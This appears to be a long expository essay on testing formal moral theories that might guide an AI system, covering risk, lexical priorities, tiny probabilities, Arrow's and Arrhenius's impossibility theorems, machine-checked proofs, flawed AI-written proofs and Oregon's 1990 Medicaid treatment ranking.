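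Changing an existing option can have the same effect as adding a new one. Suppose again that limited aggregation counts a harm only if it is at least a quarter as large as the largest harm present. A rescuer can protect a hundred people from harms of 9, ten people from harms of 30, or one person from a harm of 35. The harms of 9 count, so the rescuer should protect the hundred. If the one person's harm rises to 40, the harms of 9 no longer count, and the rescuer should protect the ten instead. The hundred lose their protection even though neither their harms nor those of the ten have changed, and the person whose harm increased is still not protected.

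The baseline can also affect the ranking. *Towards an Ethics Calculator for Use by an AGI* gives doing nothing a value of zero and counts value built or destroyed relative to that. If gains and losses have equal weight, changing the baseline shifts every total by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose instead that a life lost counts twice as much as a life gained. If a boat in port can save either two people or three, saving the three scores higher, by 3 to 2. But if the boat will save the two unless somebody turns it, turning it toward the three scores 3 − 4 = −1, which is worse than the zero for doing nothing. Someone who thinks taking help away is worse than withholding it may welcome that result, but otherwise the baseline should not affect the ranking.

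### Absolute rules under risk

An absolute rule forbids certain acts whatever the consequences. Such rules are easy to apply when everyone knows what an act will do, but driving a friend to the airport carries a small risk of killing a pedestrian. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers how a rule could treat an act that has a probability p of being the forbidden kind:

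- It could forbid the act whenever p is above 0. Almost any act might kill someone, so a rule against killing would forbid almost everything.
- It could forbid the act only when p is 1. Almost nothing is certain, so the rule would almost never apply.
- It could forbid the act when p is above some limit, such as 1%.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, shows that when a rule sets a limit on risk, its verdict can depend on whether somebody describes a project as one act or several. Suppose the rule forbids any act with more than a 1% chance of killing an innocent person. Ten acts would each save many lives, and each has an independent 0.8% chance of killing an innocent person, so the rule permits each one. But the chance that at least one of them kills somebody is 1 − 0.992¹⁰, or about 7.7%, so the rule forbids the ten acts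 as a single project.

In one example, two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a sniper can stop them only by shooting them. The moral theory allows him to kill deliberate attackers but never innocent people, and he isn't certain that the skiers know what they are doing. If the theory lets him shoot when the risk of killing an innocent person is below some limit, the risk may be below that limit for each skier but above it for the pair. The theory would then allow him to shoot each skier but not both. One reply is to judge each shot separately. But then he would be allowed to kill both skiers with two shots and forbidden to kill them with a single bullet that hits both.

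Other philosophers have replied that the limit should apply to each possible victim separately. Huemer objects that the same problem returns when several acts endanger the same person. Strangely, the rule would also let an agent expose 1,000 people to a 0.9% risk of death each, which would kill about nine of them on average, but not expose one person to a 1.1% risk.

Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person raises the same difficulty for courts. A court that required certainty could never convict anyone, but a system that convicts people despite some doubt will almost certainly punish some innocent people over the years. Huemer argues that if the absolute rule is right, setting up such a system would also seem wrong.

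A theory can avoid this problem by ranking every combination of acts by its expected value. Suppose act A raises the expected value whether or not the agent also does B, and B raises it whether or not the agent does A. Then doing both has a higher expected value than doing only one or neither, so two acts that are each worth doing are also worth doing together.

An absolute rule can take this form if the benefits of breaking it have an upper limit. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives is worth at most 100, however many people are saved, and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. No number of lives saved can then justify an action that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough number can justify one with a risk of just under 10%. The acceptable risk grows smoothly with the benefits. The drawback is that once an agent has saved enough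 people for the total value to be near 100, saving anyone else adds almost nothing.

To test whether a rule's verdict depends on how acts are grouped, a tester should apply the rule to a set of risky acts one at a time, and then to the same set treated as a single act. The verdicts should agree.

### Values that never count

Some theories rank values strictly, so that no amount of a lower value can outweigh any amount of a higher one. Sweeney's conscience-based design treats every violation of the right to life as worse than any violation of property rights, so murdering one person is worse than stealing from millions, as long as the thefts don't also put lives at risk.

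Many people would agree when the outcomes are certain, but risk changes the picture. Suppose a program first compares the chance of killing someone and looks at property only if the chances are equal. It has to choose between two ways of stopping a flood:

| Option | Chance of killing someone | Property destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Open the east gate | 1 in a billion | every home in an empty city |
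| Open the west gate | 2 in a billion | one garden fence |

The program opens the east gate, and a tester could vary the property damage in the city from one fence to every building without changing that verdict. Two real options hardly ever carry exactly the same risk of death, so property would almost never affect a decision.

A theory that gives avoiding some wrongs strict priority over avoiding others fails the continuity test. The tester takes three outcomes, such as no harm, a theft and a murder, and looks for a lottery between no harm and murder that is exactly as bad as the theft. If avoiding murder has strict priority over avoiding theft, any lottery with some chance of murder is worse than the theft, and one with zero chance of murder is better, so no lottery is exactly as bad.

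Sweeney tried to soften the boundary between his levels. If he is 55% confident that an hour of a certain pain belongs in the upper level, he puts 55% of its weight there and the rest in the lower one. This doesn't help, because even a 1% share in the upper level outweighs everything in the lower one, so any pain with some chance of belonging in the upper level gets strict priority.

Strict priorities for good things cause the same problem. Derek Parfit suggested that losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, is a change for the worse even if it brings a great net benefit to the people affected. Huemer imagines a donor who holds this view and must choose between an anti-poverty charity and an art school. If any chance of a masterpiece takes priority, all charitable money should go to art, since almost anyone might produce a masterpiece with enough training. If a masterpiece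 takes priority only when it is guaranteed, the view never affects a decision.

With a limit in between, the verdict depends on how the donor divides his gift. Suppose he has $20,000, and two struggling artists each need $10,000. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the limit, so he should give $10,000 to the poor rather than to either artist. But the chance that at least one of them succeeds is above the limit, so giving $20,000 to the pair is the best thing he can do.

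### Tiny chances of vast value

The philosopher Thomas Hurka described a useful test for any theory that maximises expected value. Pressing a button has a 51% chance of doubling all the value in the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Each press multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so the theory recommends pressing, and pressing again each time the world survives. After ten presses, the expected value is up by 22%, but the chance that anything is left is only about 0.1%. The expected value comes from that small chance of a world with 1,024 times as much value.

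If the agent has to choose the number of presses in advance and there is no maximum, the theory gives no answer, because one more press always has a higher expected value. A tester should therefore test a theory on repeated choices as well as single ones.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the problem extends well beyond expected value. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the payoff by ten and cuts the probability by only 0.1%, so each one looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance of getting them is less than one in 10²¹.

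Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive properties:

- **Reckless:** for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, however tiny, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better.
- **Timid:** in some cases, no increase in the size of a prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- **Non-transitive:** the theory's ranking breaks transitivity.

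The proof follows the same pattern as the devil's offers, starting with any certain benefit. If the theory isn't timid, there is always a larger prize that makes up for a slightly lower probability. A finite number of these steps can bring the probability down to any level above zero, and each step is an improvement. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the original benefit, so the theory is reckless.

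The offers also work as a test. The tester applies the theory to them in order and notes the first swap it rejects. If it accepts all 50,000, the tester uses it to compare the last ticket directly with the first. Ranking the last ticket higher is reckless, but not doing so violates transitivity. If the theory rejects a swap, the tester raises the prize further to see whether any prize would be enough.

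Classical utilitarianism combined with expected value is reckless because it sets no upper limit on how much good an act can do. Theories that set such a limit, or that ignore small chances, are timid.

Timidity is a more serious problem than it looks. Suppose a timid theory implies that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that the rescue depends on winning a raffle, and they improve it in steps. If the ticket wins, the first improved version has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999. This is surely better than the original. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. After 1,000 such steps, the rescue has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and saves nobody if it fails. Each step was an improvement, so the final version should be better than the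 original, but the timid theory implies that it isn't.

Timid theories can also be extremely cautious. Suppose one coin toss gives someone ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second toss gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads but adds one second to the misery on tails. If ten billion happy years is already close to the upper limit of value, a timid theory may prefer the first toss.

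Recklessness has its own problems. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize is better than any certain benefit, the same chance of an infinite prize must be too. A reckless agent would therefore give up any finite good for any chance of eternal life, however small. Recklessness also allows a gamble to be better than every one of its possible results. For example, a ticket could offer a 1/2 chance of one prize, a 1/4 chance of a second, a 1/8 chance of a third, and so on without end. The prizes are chosen so that the chance of the first is better than some starting benefit, and the chance of each later prize is better than getting the previous one for certain. The agent would therefore rather have a new ticket than whatever prize the ticket pays.

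Avoiding recklessness can conflict with the ex ante Pareto principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a certain benefit for one randomly chosen person out of n with a 1/n chance of a slightly larger benefit for everyone. Every person has better prospects under the gamble, so the principle favors it. If n is a billion, choosing the gamble means giving up a certain benefit for a one-in-a-billion chance of a huge one. This establishes only a weak form of recklessness, since a theory could accept the gamble and still limit how much any outcome can be worth.

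In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws a different lesson from the paradox. He argues that formal decision theory is a tool that stops working when values are huge, and that people can set it aside without being irrational. Someone designing a decision procedure can follow this advice by restricting its domain, for example to choices that affect fewer than ten billion people. The designer then has to say what the agent should do in larger cases, and the tester should check choices just below and just above the limit.

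## Requirements that no theory can meet together

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no theory satisfies every requirement on a given list. Beckstead and Thomas proved that every theory of risky choices is reckless, timid or non-transitive, so a tester knows to expect at least one of these before running any tests. Harsanyi's theorem similarly rules out theories that favour equality while keeping the Pareto principle and the standard axioms.

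If a theory seems to meet every requirement on such a list, the tester has made a mistake or hasn't tried the right cases. The impossibility proof usually supplies those cases as a short series of comparisons. The tester can apply the theory to each in order and see where its verdicts depart from the proof's. An author who learns this early can choose which requirement to give up instead of adjusting weights for months in search of a theory that can't exist.

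### Arrow's theorem

The best-known impossibility theorem comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved it around 1950. It concerns rules that take everybody's ranking of some options and return one social ranking. The rule has to work for every possible combination of individual rankings, and the social ranking has to be complete and transitive. Liang, in *A Formalization of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, gives Arrow's other conditions as follows:

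- **Unanimity:** if everyone ranks x above y, so does the social ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the social ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no single person whose strict preferences always become society's.

If there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all these conditions. The proof finds a dictator in any rule that meets the others:

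1. Start with everyone ranking x above y, so that society does too. Reverse people's rankings of x and y one at a time. By the end, everyone ranks y above x, and so does society. There must be a first person whose reversal stops society from ranking x above y. Call her the pivotal voter.
2. Bring in a third option, z. Let everyone before the pivotal voter rank y first, z second and x last, and let her and everyone after her rank x first, y second and z last. Society ranks x above y, because she hasn't reversed yet, and y above z, because everyone does. So it ranks x above z.
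3. Now take any rankings in which the pivotal voter puts y above z. Leave everyone's order of y and z alone, but move x to the bottom for the people before her, between y and z for her, and to the top for the people after her. Society ranks y at least as high as x, as it did just after her reversal, and x above z, as in step 2. So it ranks y above z.
4. By independence, moving x made no difference to the social ranking of y and z. Society therefore ranks y above z whenever the pivotal voter does, whatever the others think. Similar steps extend her control to every pair.

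Arrow's theorem applies to moral theories that combine several principles. The hospital that ranked its patients by a majority of three principles got a cycle. The theorem implies that any method that produces a ranking for every possible combination of the three orders, and satisfies unanimity and independence, must let one principle decide every case in which it favours one patient over another, so the other two can affect the ranking only when that principle ranks patients equally.

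A theory can avoid this impossibility if its inputs include both rankings and how well off each person would be, measured on a scale that allows comparisons between people.

| Case | Welfare under x | Welfare under y | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann 10, Bob 4 | Ann 2, Bob 5 | x |
| 2 | Ann 3, Bob 0 | Ann 2, Bob 9 | y |

Ann ranks x above y in both cases, and Bob ranks y above x. Arrow's independence condition therefore requires the same social ranking in both. Classical utilitarianism gives different rankings, because Ann has much more at stake in the first case and Bob has much more in the second. Utilitarianism still meets a weaker independence condition, since its ranking of x and y depends only on people's welfare under x and y. It also satisfies unanimity and has no dictator.

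The escape requires a common scale. If Bob's numbers could just as well be ten times larger, y would win the first case by 52 to 50. To set a common scale, the hospital would have to decide how many months of waiting are worth one year of age. Combining whole moral theories requires something similar, and the trouble with Lockhart's proposal showed how hard it is to find.

### From a small population to a huge one

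Comparable welfare doesn't help with the next theorem, which already assumes it. The theorem belongs to population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Let a welfare level of 0 be a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and consider three populations:

| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
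| Small | 100 people at 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Mixed | 100 people at 10.1 and 9,900 at 0.1 | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| Large | 10,000 people at 0.25 | 2,500 | 0.25 |

Two principles seem hard to reject. The first is that an outcome doesn't get worse if everybody in it becomes better off and extra people with lives worth living are added. Mixed is therefore at least as good as Small. The second is that, between two populations of the same size, an equal one with higher total welfare is better than an unequal one. Large is therefore better than Mixed, since the original 100 people lose 985 units of welfare in total but the other 9,900 gain 1,485.

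By transitivity, Large is better than Small, so a population of ten thousand people whose lives are barely worth living is better than one of a hundred who are thriving. The final welfare level can be as close to zero as anyone likes. For example, we can reach 0.01 by adding 202,000 people at 0.005 and then leveling everybody to 0.01. The leveling raises the total from 2,020 to 2,021.

The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. In his version, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

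Classical utilitarianism satisfies both principles and accepts the conclusion. Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by average welfare, rejects the first step because the average falls from 10 to 0.2. But it also ranks adding one miserable life above adding many happy ones. Starting with Small, adding one person at −10 lowers the average to about 9.8, while adding 100 people at 5 lowers it to 7.5. This is an instance of the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add miserable lives than happy ones. *Population ethics* (Arrhenius 2009) counts it among the counterintuitive results of existing theories.

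Critical-level theories have the same problem. They count adding a life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some positive level, such as 1. Adding 100 people at 0.5 then counts as −50, which is worse than the −11 for adding one person at −10.

We can't keep the judgement that Small is better than Large by leaving some populations unranked. Suppose we weaken the first principle to the claim that Small is not better than Mixed, which allows that the two can't be compared. Large is better than Mixed, so if Small were at least as good as Large, Small would also be better than Mixed. That contradicts the weakened principle, so Small is not even at least as good as Large. Thomas makes this point about a general version of the argument in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*.

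*How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) shows that a ranking can avoid both conclusions, though only "superficially". Its author thinks the central problem remains how much welfare the original population should give up for the sake of additional people. Spears and Budolfson argue in *Repugnant conclusions* that the usual definitions of the Repugnant Conclusion cover only some of its instances, and that every candidate ranking in population economics implies some version of it.

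Average utilitarianism does so when other people already exist. Suppose 10,000 people live at −10 whatever anyone does. Adding the 100 people from Small raises the average to about −9.8, but adding the 10,000 from Large raises it to about −4.9. The theory therefore favors adding Large, although it does not rank Large above Small when the two populations are compared on their own.

### Arrhenius's sixth theorem

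The numerical argument is easy to escape for anyone willing to say that adding people with poor but worthwhile lives can make the world worse. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved six impossibility theorems, some of which avoid relying on the principle such people reject. He favours the sixth. It assumes that a finite series of slight steps connects the worst lives to the best, each step about as small as the pleasure of eating a gram of chocolate. Its conditions are:

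- **Egalitarian Dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority:** raising enough people from barely good lives to excellent ones makes up for a slight loss to one person.
- **Non-Elitism:** if one person is better off than others, a slight loss to that person is worth accepting when it brings enough of the others up to that person's new level.
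- **Weak Non-Sadism:** there is some number of terrible lives such that adding any number of good lives is at least as good as adding them.
- **Weak Quality Addition:** there is some number of terrible lives such that, whoever else exists, adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of barely good ones.

No transitive ranking satisfies all five conditions. In Thomas's reconstruction, lives at levels 1, 2 and 3 are barely good. The proof begins by applying the second and third conditions repeatedly until slight losses add up to enormous ones. For example, if a person falls 1,000 steps from a barely good life to a terrible one, and ten improved lives make up for each step, then 10,000 improved lives make up for the whole fall.

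The first part of the proof compares five populations. Each is at least as good as the one before, and the fifth is better than the fourth. The letters stand for numbers of people.

| | Population | Reason it is no worse than the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n excellent lives, and b + 2d at level 3 | – |
| 2 | n + b excellent lives, and 2d terrible ones | General Non-Extreme Priority, repeated |
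| 3 | n + b excellent lives, c at level 1 and f at level 2 | Weak Non-Sadism, used twice |
| 4 | n + b + c + f lives at level 2 | Non-Elitism, repeated |
| 5 | n + b + c + f lives at level 3 | Egalitarian Dominance |

The last population is better than the first. If f is larger than 2d, both contain at least b + 2d people at level 3. If we treat those people as a fixed background, adding n excellent lives is worse than adding some larger number of barely good lives.

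The second part brings in the terrible lives. Let k be the number of people whose rise from barely good to excellent makes up for m people falling from barely good to terrible. Then:

1. Add k + n excellent lives to the background. By the first part, adding some huge number of barely good lives is better.
2. Among those barely good lives, raise k to excellent and lower m to terrible. By the choice of k, this is at least as good.
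3. Both populations now contain the background and k excellent lives, so treat all of these as the new background. Adding n excellent lives to it is worse than adding m terrible lives and a large number of barely good ones.

This works however large n is, and for any number of terrible lives at any negative level, so it contradicts Weak Quality Addition. Classical utilitarianism violates that condition because ten extra lives at level 10 add 100 units of value, while 1,000 lives at −10 and 100,000 at 0.25 together add 15,000.

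The proofs depend on the exact wording of the requirements. Arrhenius let the number of terrible lives in Weak Quality Addition depend on who else exists, but Thomas found that Arrhenius's proof works only if that number is the same for every background population. Thomas also points out that some of Arrhenius's informal statements let the number of people needed to make up for a slight loss depend on the background population, in which case the proofs fail.

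The theorem is also less of a problem than it looks for a decision procedure with a limited domain, because going from the third population to the fourth takes an enormous number of people. If ten people have to gain for each slight loss, every step down multiplies the size of the group by 11, and after 1,000 steps the group has more than 10¹⁰⁴¹ members. A theory that only has to rank populations of up to ten billion might therefore satisfy all five conditions. The same limit would not avoid the numerical argument, which needs only 10,000 people.

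Someone who rejects the first step of the numerical argument may also doubt Weak Non-Sadism. If adding barely good lives to a thriving population can make it much worse, then adding enough of them might be worse than adding a few thousand terrible lives. Weak Non-Sadism is weaker than the principle it replaces, but some of its appeal comes from the same idea, that adding good lives doesn't make the world worse.

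### Lives that small steps don't connect

A theorist can also avoid the conflict by denying that slight steps connect the best lives to the worst. The philosopher Roger Crisp imagines a soul choosing between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, which lasts 77 years, and the life of an oyster, which is mildly pleasant and lasts as long as the soul likes. Each extra day makes the oyster's life slightly better, but many people think no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's.

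Thornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* describes Lexical Totalism, a theory that fits this judgement. It gives each life two scores: h for higher goods such as love, autonomy and meaning, and l for lower goods such as mild pleasure. It adds up each score across the population and ranks populations by total h, using total l only to break ties. Haydn might score (5, 0) and the oyster (0, 1,000,000), so Haydn's life is better.

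The theory satisfies all five of Arrhenius's conditions, as Thomas and Erik Carlson have pointed out. A slight loss never involves higher goods, so enough gains in lower goods can always make up for it. An excellent life always contains higher goods, so raising somebody to that level makes up for any slight loss. But no number of slight losses can reduce Haydn's life to the level of the oyster's, so the proof's step from the third population to the fourth fails.

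Lexical Totalism violates Inequality Aversion, a condition in Arrhenius's second and third theorems. This condition implies that turning any number of Haydns into hundred-year oysters is acceptable if enough ninety-nine-year oysters also get an extra year. Few people will mind rejecting that. In the numerical argument, Lexical Totalism also rejects the step from Mixed to Large, provided the best-off lives in Mixed contain love and autonomy and the lives in Large contain only mild pleasure.

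One argument for small steps is that love, autonomy and meaning all seem to come in small amounts, so two lives that differ only by a little autonomy would differ only slightly in welfare. Thornley lists several replies. John Stuart Mill thought that higher pleasures depend on different faculties from lower ones, so there may be no smooth path between them. Jacob Nebel suggests that whether a life is meaningful at all may matter most. A very good life might also need several goods at once, so that losing the last trace of one causes a sharp drop in welfare. Thornley thinks these replies are plausible enough that nobody can dismiss a theory just for denying the small steps.

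### Small steps in risk

Thornley answers Lexical Totalism by replacing small steps in welfare with small steps in risk. A minister considering a childcare subsidy can't know how many children it will lead people to have, and a couple deciding whether to have a child can't know how many grandchildren will follow. A theory that guides such decisions has to rank risky prospects, and a probability can always change by a tiny amount.

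He therefore weakens Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority. The new versions require only that gains to enough other people make up for some small increase in the risk of a person's loss, rather than for the loss itself. The increase could be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If a coin with that chance of landing heads had been tossed a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, the chance of even one head would be below 10⁻⁷³.

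Suppose a change raises Haydn's risk of falling to the level of an oyster by 1/r and gives m oysters a slightly better life. The new condition implies that, for some r and m, this change is acceptable whatever Haydn's risk already is. If the change is made r times, with different oysters each time, Haydn is certain to fall and r × m oysters gain. By transitivity, the result is at least as good as the starting point. The original Non-Elitism condition therefore holds even where there is a gap between levels of welfare. The same reasoning restores General Non-Extreme Priority, and the rest of Arrhenius's proof still works.

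If Lexical Totalism ranks prospects by the expected amount of each good, it rejects the first change. Any increase in Haydn's risk lowers the expected amount of higher goods, and no amount of oyster pleasure can outweigh that. The program that flooded an empty city to avoid an extra one-in-a-billion risk of death made the same kind of choice. If the theory ignores Haydn's risk below some limit, it accepts the early changes and rejects the one that crosses the limit.

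This is a serious drawback, but the argument has the same structure as the devil's offers, and people who accepted a timid theory there may accept one here. The required numbers are also a problem. The new conditions are most convincing when each step increases the risk by 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but the series then has 10¹⁰⁰ steps and needs at least that many oysters, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If each step increases the risk by one in a million, a million steps are enough, but it is less obvious that better days for oysters justify each increase.

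Not everyone thinks a theory must avoid repugnant conclusions. When Thornley posted his paper *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economist Dean Spears praised it but asked people to stop writing as if a satisfactory theory had to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. He said a satisfactory population ethics is possible without that requirement. Thornley agreed and explained that his title was a riff on one of Arrhenius's. Anyone who keeps the requirement has to give up another, or follow Peter Eckersley's proposal to make an AI system's objectives uncertain.

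### Theorems that computers check

Thomas found the mistake in Arrhenius's proof by hand. Proof assistants are more reliable, and researchers have used them to check proofs of Arrow's theorem for over twenty years.

*Social Choice Theory in HOL* describes how Nipkow first formalised one of the economist John Geanakoplos's proofs of Arrow's theorem in Isabelle in 2002. The published proof took about a page and a half, and the Isabelle version took about six. Nipkow found no errors in the published proof, but a second proof by Geanakoplos had missing cases. Nipkow also quotes the philosopher Richard Routley, who wrote decades ago that the standard textbook proofs of the theorem were invalid. Hardly anyone noticed Routley's paper, which had three citations on Google Scholar when Nipkow checked, compared with more than 5,000 for Arrow's book.

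Holliday, Norman and Pacuit (2021), in *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover*, report that a counterexample showed Arrow's original statement of the theorem to be false for more than three candidates. Another counterexample refuted Routley's extension of the theorem to infinite populations. Liang's version of the pivotal-voter proof is written in Lean, a newer proof assistant. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, used Lean to verify the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, including the uniqueness of the utility scale. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) covers theorems about when a ranking of options with several attributes can be represented by adding up a separate score for each attribute. A calculator like Sweeney's assumes that the ranking can be represented this way.

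In population ethics, Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, used Isabelle to check a simpler relative of Arrhenius's theorems, Parfit's mere addition paradox. It resembles the argument about Small, Mixed and Large, except that the original people are no better off in Mixed than in Small. They encoded three judgements:

- Small is better than Large.
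- Mixed is at least as good as Small.
- Large is better than Mixed.

Isabelle proved that these three claims contradict each other if betterness is transitive. Without transitivity, its model finder built a small example in which all three are true. The proof is trivial, because the program treats the populations as labels and has no information about anyone's welfare. The experiments with weaker versions of transitivity are more interesting. The contradiction disappears if the ranking only has to avoid cycles of strict betterness, because Small and Mixed could then be equally good.

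Parent and Benzmüller report that quasi-transitivity, which requires only strict betterness to be transitive, also removes the contradiction. This works only if several possible worlds can fit the description of one population. If each population is a single world, Small is better than Large and Large is better than Mixed, so quasi-transitivity makes Small better than Mixed, which contradicts the second judgement. Merely requiring that there be no strict cycles still avoids the contradiction in that case, but Gustafsson's card draws can turn such a ranking of ties into a strict cycle.

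### Theorems that computers find

Computers can also search for new impossibility theorems. A SAT solver is a program that takes a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables and looks for values that satisfy them all. In 2009 Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin used one to prove Arrow's theorem. They ran it on the case of two voters and three options with no ties, where each voter has six possible rankings, giving 36 combinations. A voting rule assigns a social ranking to each combination, which allows about 10²⁸ rules. The solver uses Arrow's conditions to eliminate huge groups of rules at a time, and finds that none is left. Tang and Lin then proved by hand that if a rule met the conditions for more voters or options, one would also meet them in this small case.

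In 2011, Christian Geist and Ulle Endriss automated the search for requirements that can't be met together. They studied how to extend a ranking of single objects to a ranking of sets of objects, which matters when a choice leaves several outcomes possible. Their program tried combinations of 20 axioms and found 84 impossibility theorems, some of them new.

A solver's answer is only as reliable as the translation of the problem into variables. The theorem in *The Incompatibility of Fishburn-Strategyproofness and Pareto-Efficiency* (Brandt, Eberl and colleagues, 2025) was first obtained with a solver. It covers rules that choose winners from people's rankings and treat all voters alike. With at least three voters and three options, no such rule is both Pareto-efficient and proof against a certain kind of dishonest voting. Nobody had verified the translation used in the original proof, so Brandt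 and colleagues rebuilt the whole argument in Isabelle, including the step from the small case to larger ones.

A tester can use the same method on a moral theory's requirements before anyone has written the theory:

1. Choose a small set of options, such as Small, Mixed and Large.
2. Create a variable for each ordered pair, meaning "the first is at least as good as the second". Three options need six variables, which allow 64 combinations of answers.
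3. Write each requirement as a condition on the variables, and run the solver.
4. If no combination works, remove one requirement at a time to see which of them cause the conflict.

For the three populations, none of the 64 combinations satisfies transitivity, both principles and the requirement that Large is not better than Small. If the solver finds a combination that meets all the requirements in another case, they are compatible for those options but may conflict when the tester adds more options.

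### Proofs written by AI

A solver needs somebody to supply the requirements. Language models can propose their own, although an informal test that one user posted on a forum went badly. The user asked Claude, a model made by the company Anthropic, for new impossibility proofs about ethics in three separate sessions:

- One proof concluded that uncertainty about morality offers no escape from Arrhenius's theorems. A commenter called this fairly obvious, since a theory that takes uncertainty into account still ranks populations. The proof also introduced an axiom about agreement that it never used.
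- Another concerned theories that value both total welfare and reducing people's worst complaints. The definition of a complaint did all the work, and the part about total welfare was irrelevant.
- The last one showed that an AI system can't meet five reasonable requirements at once. It was a special case of a theorem from 1970, in which Sen proved that respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with even minimal individual liberty.

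The commenter also noticed an axiom about populations that differ "by at most some fixed bounded amount", a phrase illustrated with examples but not defined. Any two finite populations differ by some bounded amount.

AI can write difficult proofs. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical theorems far harder than any of Arrhenius's, and proof assistants checked some of those proofs step by step.

But a well-known open problem in mathematics usually comes with a precise statement, so the remaining task is to prove or refute it. In ethics, most of the difficulty is in choosing requirements that people care about and that conflict in a way nobody had noticed. The forum proofs went wrong at that step, and success in mathematics is weaker evidence of skill at it. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* proposes finding the AI methods that do best on questions with checkable answers, then using them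 on philosophical questions. The commenter's experience is a reason for caution, because he had found language models surprisingly bad at formal philosophy given how good they had become at mathematics. He guessed that they learn from far more bad philosophical reasoning than bad mathematical reasoning.

Requiring a model to write its proofs in Lean would have caught some of these faults. Lean wouldn't accept an axiom that gives examples instead of a definition, and anyone can delete an unused axiom and see that the proof still works. But Lean would have accepted the special case of Sen's theorem, because it is true. Holliday and colleagues hope that formal proofs will eventually allow automated searches of everything already proved, which could help a tester recognise an old theorem under a new name.

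## Searching for inputs that give unacceptable verdicts

A theory can pass every test for cycles, dominance and stability and still recommend something appalling. To find such verdicts, a tester has to choose which of countless possible cases to try, and somebody has to judge the results. Oregon faced both problems in 1990, when it ranked most medical treatments by a single formula.

### Oregon's list of treatments

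In 1987 Oregon stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes. A seven-year-old boy with leukaemia died that December after the state refused to pay for a bone-marrow transplant. The legislature wanted a more defensible way to decide what to fund, and in 1989 it created a commission to rank treatments by importance. The state would fund treatments from the top of the list down until the money ran out.

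The commission gave each treatment a score, with the lowest scores ranking highest:

score = cost / ((quality of life with treatment − quality of life without it) × years the effect lasts)

Good health counted as 1 and death as 0. To set the values in between, interviewers telephoned 1,001 Oregonians and asked them to rate 23 symptoms and six limitations on daily life. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, part of a federal evaluation, describes this survey. Baker (1999) works through the formula in *Cost-Effectiveness Articles*, a set of lecture notes. A year of chronic pain, stiffness or weakness counted as 0.747 of a healthy year, and surgery for appendicitis scored 122, meaning it cost $122 per healthy year gained.

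Oregon's first list became public in May 1990 and covered about 2,000 procedures, according to Perry and Hotze (2011) in *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services*. State staff members DiPrete and Coffman recall in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that treating crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking ranked above treatments for very serious conditions. The medical news site CancerNetwork reported that the commission's chair called the list "disastrous" and said the computer had made diaper rash a top concern. In the best-known example, dental caps for teeth with exposed pulp were in about the same part of the list as surgery for appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, both of which can kill, according to Baron and Ubel (2001) in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*.

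The formula ranks treatments by how much good each dollar does, so a cheap treatment can rank high even if it does little for each patient. Baker reports that one operation for ectopic pregnancy cost as much as capping 105 teeth, so a near tie meant that 105 caps were rated as doing about as much good as one operation. That is still hard to accept, but it doesn't imply that one cap matters as much as one woman's life. The physician David Eddy, whose defence of the method Baker summarises, complained that some critics had overlooked the cost.

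Inaccurate estimates probably caused some of the odd rankings. Nobody had measured cost-effectiveness for most treatments, so the commission relied heavily on doctors' estimates. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared the 1990 list with published estimates and found almost no relation between the two rankings (a rank correlation of −0.08, where 1 is a perfect match). The list was therefore a poor test of whether ranking by cost-effectiveness is acceptable.

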